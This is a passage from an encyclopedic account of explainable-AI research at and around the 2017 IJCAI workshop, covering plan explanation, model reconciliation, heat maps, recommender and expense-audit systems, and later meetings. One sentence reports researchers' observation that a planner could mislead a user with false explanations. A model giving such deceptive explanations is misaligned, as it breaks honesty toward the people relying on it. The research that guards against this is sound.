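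Computing time grew steeply with the number of differences. Block-stacking explanations took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. A faster approximation cut the time by more than half on two logistics problems, but its explanations for them must have been incomplete, because it returned three facts when a complete explanation needed at least five.

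The group then tested the idea on people. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made a map out of date. In the first part, 22 people explained routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's map. Most explanations listed every difference between the maps, but participants told to be brief mostly gave the smallest set that fully explained the route. Some participants also compared the route's cost with that of a particular alternative, much as Fox and colleagues had proposed.

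In the second part, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best available. Those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly afterwards. The analysis did not compare them with people who judged the same routes without an explanation, so it does not show how much the explanations helped.

The study also measured the trade-off between Kambhampati's two remedies. On average, the robot's best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts. Routes that matched the person's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, while compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. Even when a route was the best one on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to the game's scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route, since people are not perfect planners.

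### What each approach assumes about the user

Fox and colleagues' method works only if the user can name an alternative and accepts the planner's model. If the nurse asks, "Why not the short corridor?", the robot can answer that the short corridor takes 11 minutes and the long one 8. But she believes the short corridor takes 5, and the comparison doesn't include the wet floor. She may conclude that the robot has the wrong figures.

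Model reconciliation doesn't require the user to name an alternative, but the agent must have M_h, and the user must accept the corrections and be able to work out the best plan from the corrected model as well as the planner can. The 2017 paper states the last of these assumptions explicitly. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, notes that reconciliation changes the user's model, while a contrastive question adds the user's constraints to the system's model.

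The main objection to reconciliation is that M_h exists only in the user's head. If the robot wrongly assumes that the nurse knows about the wet floor, it will leave out the one fact she needs. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that an agent would have to learn the human's model, but they assumed it was available so that they could study the explanations. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a later survey of their own work, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati still required the agent to know both the person's mental model and a model of what the person can physically do.

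One approach is to learn from people's judgements of plans, the listed topic of Kambhampati's talk. A learned score can indicate that a plan will look strange, but not which fact the person is missing. Another approach, suggested in the 2017 paper, is to consider several possible models and narrow them down through dialogue.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that starts from the user's question, which already reveals part of M_h. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model searches the robot's lists of known objects, objects in view and possible actions for the mismatch with M_h. In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79%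 of unmet requirements. The second figure rose to 92% when the researchers added a dictionary of obscure names, such as the product name the robot used for a kitchen cabinet.

Besch and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the agent's model is the correct one. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the robot updates its model. But the system only explains why an action is unavailable, and they left explaining why a whole plan is best to future work.

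The 2017 definition requires every correction to agree with M. Chakraborti and colleagues noted that without this restriction, a planner could deceive the user with false explanations. For example, a false claim that the short corridor was closed would satisfy the nurse as well as the truth about the floor.

### Explainable agency

Mohan Sridharan, of the University of Auckland, was listed to speak at the workshop on "Explainable Agency". He had developed the idea with Langley, Meadows and colleagues in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, which defines it as an autonomous agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. A self-driving car, for example, might explain to its passenger why it took an unfamiliar turn. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025)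 summarises the idea as requiring knowledge in a form that supports explanation, a memory of the agent's experiences, and a way to retrieve and use what is stored. The agent should also have four abilities, one of which is explaining the choices it made during planning. The idea is therefore broader than Fox and colleagues' six questions, but less specific about what would count as an answer.

### Later research on explaining plans

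*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that Magazzeni's group built to compare plans. It runs alongside an existing planner. The user picks from a fixed set of question types, such as why one action comes before another. The program converts the question into a constraint, has the planner solve the constrained problem, checks the new plan against the original model, and lists the differences in actions and cost.

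In their warehouse example, a robot called Tom drives away from a shelf without picking up the pallet there. The original plan takes 20.003 time units. When the user insists that Tom pick up the pallet, the planner has him put it straight down again, and the plan takes 23.504. Fox and colleagues had foreseen this undoing problem. The user then insists that Tom deliver the pallet, and the resulting plan takes 21.505.

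In the model, robots must scan a shelf before storing anything on it and cannot scan while carrying a pallet, which is probably why Tom left the pallet behind. Model reconciliation could have given the user that rule directly, but here the user has to infer it from three timetables. Cashmore and colleagues noted that their method assumes a correct model and pointed to model reconciliation for when the model is wrong.

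A single alternative plan is also only one example. Eifler and Hoffmann's *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) answered "Why not?" by calculating which goals conflict in every possible plan. In their delivery example, if the blue truck visits the café, either one package goes undelivered or two packages cannot share a truck. Their first test involved only six people, all planning researchers.

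In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) added language models that translate users' questions into formal ones and the answers back into ordinary language. Conventional planning software computes the conflicts. They asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon, with points for each activity they fitted in. Half used the conversational system, and half chose from fixed questions with template answers. The conversational group found the explanations more helpful. It averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27 and the other group averaged 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Conversation therefore had no clear advantage over templates by the workshop organisers' standard, which was better task performance.

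*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Kambhampati's group, still defines an explanation as a model update that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal for the human too. But *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) questions the preference for the smallest update, because there can be several smallest explanations, and users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

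Other researchers have extended the 2017 ideas to new kinds of system. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies contrastive questions to systems in which some quantities change continuously, such as a battery's charge. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) brings model reconciliation to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The method still relies on standard techniques that alter a neural network's inputs to see which ones matter. Unlike a planner, a network trained this way has no readable list of actions and requirements to compare with the user's beliefs.

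## The wider programme and the community it brought together

Planning was well represented at the workshop, but speakers and authors also came from computer vision, robotics, recommender systems and business software. The record of who attended is incomplete, which makes it harder to judge whether the workshop brought them together as a community. The website that held the proceedings appears to be offline, and the number of accepted papers is unknown.

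### The papers

Later authors cite Biran and Cotton's survey, Miller and colleagues' critique, and Fox and colleagues' planning paper as workshop papers. Brinton's *A Framework for Explanation of Machine Learning Decisions* (2017) describes two general techniques for explaining a model's outputs. A bibliography entry for it links to a file on the workshop's site whose name begins with the number 2, so the site probably numbered its papers, but the last number is unknown. The 2020 review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* cites a fifth workshop paper, on robots that make tools.

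The evidence for a sixth paper is weaker. In *Using Explanations to Improve Ensembling of Visual Question Answering Systems*, Rajani and Mooney combined several programs that answer questions about pictures. Their paper does not name the workshop, but the file name of the copy on their university's server includes "xai17".

| Known or probable workshop paper | Subject |
|---|---|
| Biran and Cotton, *Explanation and justification in machine learning* | Survey of research on explaining and justifying predictions |
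| Brinton, *A Framework for Explanation of Machine Learning Decisions* | Explaining the outputs of any machine-learning model |
| Fox, Long and Magazzeni, *Explainable Planning* | Answering users' questions about plans |
| Miller and colleagues, *Explainable AI* | Neglect of the social sciences in research on explanation |
| Rajani and Mooney, *Using Explanations to Improve Ensembling of Visual Question Answering Systems* (probable) | Using explanations to decide which program to trust |
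| Sheh and others, *Towards explainable tool creation by a robot* | Explanation in robots that make tools |

Brinton's first technique adapts principal components analysis, a standard way of replacing many related measurements with a few combined ones. The usual combinations are often hard for a person to interpret, and Brinton wanted dimensions that would support an explanation. His second technique tests how the model's output changes along those dimensions. With Anna's loan application, for example, one dimension might combine income, savings and debts into a rough measure of ability to repay. The program could raise it step by step to find where the refusal turned into an approval. Neither technique requires knowledge of how the model works inside. But the explanation is limited by the chosen dimensions, and if none of them included Anna's postcode, the tests would never reveal that the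 postcode mattered.

The tool-making paper was probably connected with Wicaksono's doctoral project, which he presented at the main conference in *Towards A Relational Approach For Tool Creation By Robots* (2017). His robot was meant to learn from experience how to use objects as tools and, if none was suitable, to design and build a new one. Cheap 3D printing had made this last step feasible.

### The announced speakers

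The IJCAI schedule seems to assign the workshop a room for all of 20 August but does not list individual sessions. The speaker list survives in a repost of the announcement.

| Speaker | Institution | Announced subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trevor Darrell | University of California, Berkeley | Deep networks for perception, action and explanation |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Arizona State University | Explicability and explanations in agents that work with people |
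| Freddy Lecue | Accenture Technology Labs, Dublin, and the French institute INRIA | Explaining anomalies in company data |
| Daniele Magazzeni | King's College London | Explainable planning |
| Darryn Reid | Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia | Uncertainty, resource allocation and trust |
| Raymond Sheh | Curtin University | Why people want explanations |
| Barry Smyth | University College Dublin | Explanations in recommender systems |
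| Mohan Sridharan | University of Auckland | Explainable agency |

The Intelligent Robots Group later confirmed Sheh's talk, but the announcement is the only evidence for most of the others, and it may not match what happened on the day. It gives no title or abstract for Reid's talk, so only the subject is known. Eight talks would have filled much of the day, probably leaving little time for each paper.

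The speakers were a much broader group than the machine-learning teams that DARPA was funding. Only Darrell's abstract is mainly about deep networks, although deep learning had revived interest in explanation. Kambhampati, Magazzeni and Sridharan studied agents that reason about what to do, Lecue combined machine learning with stored knowledge, and Smyth studied recommendations.

### Pictures, sentences and heat maps

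Darrell planned to describe vision networks that explain their outputs in words or visually, and networks that transfer what they have learned from one kind of data to another, which reduces the need for large sets of labelled examples. He named two uses for the explanations, fine-grained recognition (telling similar categories apart, such as species of bird) and visuomotor control (in which a network turns what a robot or vehicle sees into movements).

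Recurrent networks produced the verbal explanations, choosing each word based on the picture and the words so far. A useful sentence about a bird has to mention a feature that is visible in the photograph and distinguishes the species from similar ones. "It has wings" meets the first condition but not the second. "It has a red eye" might meet both, but the network that generated the sentence may have learned only that people mention red eyes when they describe this species, while the network that classified the bird could have relied on the water in the background. In Biran and Cotton's terms, such a sentence justifies the classification but does not necessarily explain it.

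A heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the answer, is closer to the network's own working. Rajani and Mooney produced theirs by tracing the network's answer back through its layers to the regions of the picture that contributed to it. They then used the maps, unusually, as evidence for another program.

Rajani and Mooney wanted to combine three systems for visual question answering, in which a system sees a photograph and a question such as "What is the man eating?" and must give a short answer. One common method, called stacking, trains another classifier to decide which answers to accept, based on how confident each system is. Rajani and Mooney gave the classifier further information, including the type of question, its words, and features of the image. They also compared the systems' heat maps in pairs, which gave the classifier three measures of agreement.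 If two systems answer "pizza" and relied on the same part of the picture, their agreement should count for more than if one relied on the plate and the other on the wall.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single system | 62.56% |
| Voting among the three systems | 60.31% |
| Stacking | 62.59% |
| Stacking with question and answer types | 62.73% |
| As above, with the words of the question | 63.12% |
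| As above, with image features | 65.44% |
| As above, with agreement between heat maps | 65.54% |

Each row from "Stacking" onwards adds to the one before it. Image features account for 2.32 points of the improvement and agreement between heat maps for 0.10, but the 0.10 is doubtful. Heat maps took a lot of computation, so Rajani and Mooney tested that version on a random subset of 60,864 questions, while the other scores come from the full test set of 244,302. They acknowledged that the two were not directly comparable but still saw a small improvement. With a subset of that size, random sampling alone can easily move a score by 0.2 points, so the result does not show that the idea works, though it is a reasonable one. Running both versions on the same subset would have been a fairer test.

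No person sees the explanations in this experiment, so it falls outside the organisers' definition, which was about helping users.

### Recommendations chosen for their reasons

Smyth planned to argue for a similar change in recommender systems, which suggest films, books, news and romantic partners. These systems usually choose items first, then add a reason in a separate step, such as "because you liked this other film". Smyth wanted explanations to help determine which items a system recommends and in what order.

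Suppose a travel site rates two hotels for a customer (the example is not Smyth's). Hotel A has a slightly higher predicted rating, but the only available explanation is that similar customers booked it. Hotel B is quieter and cheaper than the other hotels on the page, and reviews support both claims. A conventional system would list A first and then generate an explanation for it, while the kind Smyth proposed might list B first because the case for it is stronger.

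This has a clear advantage over an explanation added afterwards, because the stated reasons influenced the ranking. The customer can also check them. But a hotel that is easy to argue for is not always the one the customer would enjoy most, and some good predictions rest on patterns that nobody can put into words. Smyth's abstract gives no results to show whether the gain in clarity is worth the loss in accuracy.

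### Why was the hotel so expensive?

Lecue spoke about explanation at Accenture, the consultancy he worked for, which wanted to find unusual items in its employees' travel expenses and understand what caused them. His abstract mentions more than 80 million expense lines from 191,346 employees, and a second project on the risks in more than 600,000 client deals. *Explaining and Predicting Abnormal Expenses at Large Scale* (Lecue and Wu, 2017) describes the expenses system in detail.

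Lecue and Wu's article includes a sample record of a 550-dollar hotel stay in Austin, Texas, from 3 to 5 August 2015. An ordinary expenses program can show that such a stay cost more than usual, but an auditor then has to ask the employee why. Their system looks for the cause outside the company's records. It collects news reports and public listings of concerts, conferences, sports matches and political events, and compares them with the place and date of the expense. If a large festival was in town, the price may have been high for everyone.

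To do this for many cities, the system has to recognise when events with different names are of the same kind. It uses knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, for instance that a certain festival is a music event and takes place in Austin. The system can then learn a rule about music events in general and apply it to a festival it has no expense records for. It uses these rules to explain past expenses and predict future ones.

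Events near an expensive hotel may have nothing to do with its price. Lecue and Wu's data contained an average of 187 planned events per city per day, and 981 news articles a day for each large city, so something was nearly always happening nearby. A learned rule helps because it requires the same kind of event to occur repeatedly with high prices, but it still records only an association and may miss the real cause. Lecue and Wu described accuracy as an open problem for an earlier method they built on.

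Their article puts the number of expense items in 2015 at about 1.34 billion, which would be 19 a day for every employee. The talk's figure of 80 million, a little over one a day, is easier to believe. They wrote that auditors used the system daily, and estimated that Accenture could cut its travel spending by 7.8% if it enforced the rules the system had learned. The company had not yet achieved that saving.

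Lecue and Wu were also answering a different kind of question from most people at the workshop. Their auditor wants to know why the hotel bill was high, whereas an engineer who asks for an explanation of a black-box model wants to know why the model flagged it. An explanation for the auditor is about hotels in Austin, so it could be correct even if nobody understood how the system had found it. It still fits the organisers' emphasis on users' tasks, because an auditor who knows about the festival can approve the bill.

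### Other meetings on explanation

The Melbourne workshop was one of at least six meetings on explanation or interpretability in the second half of 2017. A workshop on explainable computer vision was scheduled for 26 July. Its call for papers (2017) covered image captioning and natural-language explanations of decisions, so Darrell's talk would have suited it equally well.

The closest related workshop in time and place was the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, held in Sydney on 10 August at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It had first met the year before. According to ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, it was for researchers who study how interpretable predictive models are, build interpretable ones, or develop methods for interpreting black boxes. Its topics ranged from measuring interpretability and setting out axioms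 for it to the psychology of human concepts. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) includes papers on a formal framework for the interpretability of procedures and a method for interpreting classifiers through interactions between attributes. Because the workshop covered the psychology of concepts, Miller and colleagues' interest in psychology fitted there too. Research on explaining plans from hand-written models fitted less easily, because the workshop was about predictive models.

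In Europe, the Workshop on Explainable Computational Intelligence (XCI) met in Santiago de Compostela on 4 September. The Association for Computational Linguistics published its papers as *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Explainable Computational Intelligence (XCI 2017)* (Pereira-Fariña and Reed, 2017). One paper was about what makes explainable systems trustworthy, and another was about clarifying ambiguous sentences. The workshop gave more attention to the wording of explanations than the Melbourne workshop did, but it was small, and its printed proceedings have only 20 pages.

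CEx, a workshop on comprehensibility and explanation held in Bari on 16 and 17 November 2017, came closest to the IJCAI workshop in breadth. Its organisers drew on research into ontologies and knowledge representation, the combination of neural networks with symbolic methods, human-computer interaction and the design of working systems. They also said people were demanding explanations because of concerns about liability and responsibility, which the IJCAI organisers, who emphasised human-machine teams, mostly left to others. The programme included a paper by Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton on training a decision tree to imitate a neural network, and one by Doran and colleagues on what "explainable AI" really means. In December, the machine-learning conference NIPS held a symposium on interpretable machine learning, whose subjects included auditing black-box models.

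Researchers could discuss explanation at several meetings, more than one of which spanned different specialities. The Melbourne workshop stood out for the attention it gave to agents that plan and act, alongside systems that classify or recommend.

IJCAI had hosted workshops on explanation before 2017. Thomas Roth-Berghofer and others had run a series on explanation-aware computing since the mid-2000s, and it had met at IJCAI in 2009 and 2011. Those workshops came after the decline of expert systems and before the surge of interest in deep learning. The 2017 workshop began a new series under the name "Explainable AI", which DARPA had made popular.

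### What participants did next

Ian Watson, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, provides the clearest evidence that the workshop brought someone into the field. On a web page last updated in July 2018, he wrote that he had "recently started research in XAI following attendance" at the Melbourne workshop. He listed two papers from his group, both at a 2018 workshop in Stockholm on explanation in case-based reasoning. He gave both the same title, about explaining recommender systems' rankings, so one of the titles is probably wrong. The subject is close to Smyth's, but Watson did not say which talk or conversation had interested him.

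Sheh's group also credited the workshop. He had been working on explanation before he attended, so his account is evidence that the discussions were useful to someone already in the field. Two accounts are too few to show how common either experience was, and both come from people who chose to write about the event on their own web pages.

The papers suggest that some participants had worked separately before the workshop, though Mooney's and Darrell's groups were already connected. Rajani and Mooney's paper, written before the workshop, cited research on vision, language and machine learning, including work by Darrell's group, which had helped to build the strongest of their three systems. It did not cite the planning or psychology research that others were presenting, which suggests that some contributors had a good deal to learn from the others.

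Later meetings developed some of the material. Planning researchers had attended the 2017 workshop, and in 2018 their main international conference, ICAPS, held a workshop on explainable planning. ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018) lists David Aha, one of the organisers of the 2017 workshop, as its invited speaker, on how XAI related to explainable planning. In December 2018, a workshop in Melbourne addressed the design of interfaces for explanations. In *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, Newn, Singh and Madumal (2018) used interaction design methods to decide how an artificial agent should present its explanations to users. The proceedings cite the papers by Fox and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, who worked at the same university as Newn and his co-authors.

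Near the beginning of their review for DARPA's programme, Mueller and colleagues also quoted at length from Biran and Cotton's workshop survey to show why explanation had become urgent. In the passage, Biran and Cotton argue that models had become harder to interpret just as people were using them for more tasks and letting them make more decisions.

The IJCAI workshop met again in Stockholm in July 2018, and its organisers coordinated with three other workshops. The human interpretability workshop was in the same city that month because ICML and IJCAI were meeting there together. Researchers could move between groups that had met separately in Sydney and Melbourne a year earlier, although the conferences' shared location probably helped as much as the organisers' coordination.

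The series continued with little change of format. IJCAI's page for the 2020 edition lists nearly the same page limits as the 2018 call, the organisers still published papers only on a website, and Aha was still one of the hosts. But reviewers no longer knew the authors' names, and submissions went through the public reviewing platform OpenReview. The pandemic delayed the meeting until 8 January 2021, four months after the papers had gone online. The series was still running at IJCAI in August 2025.
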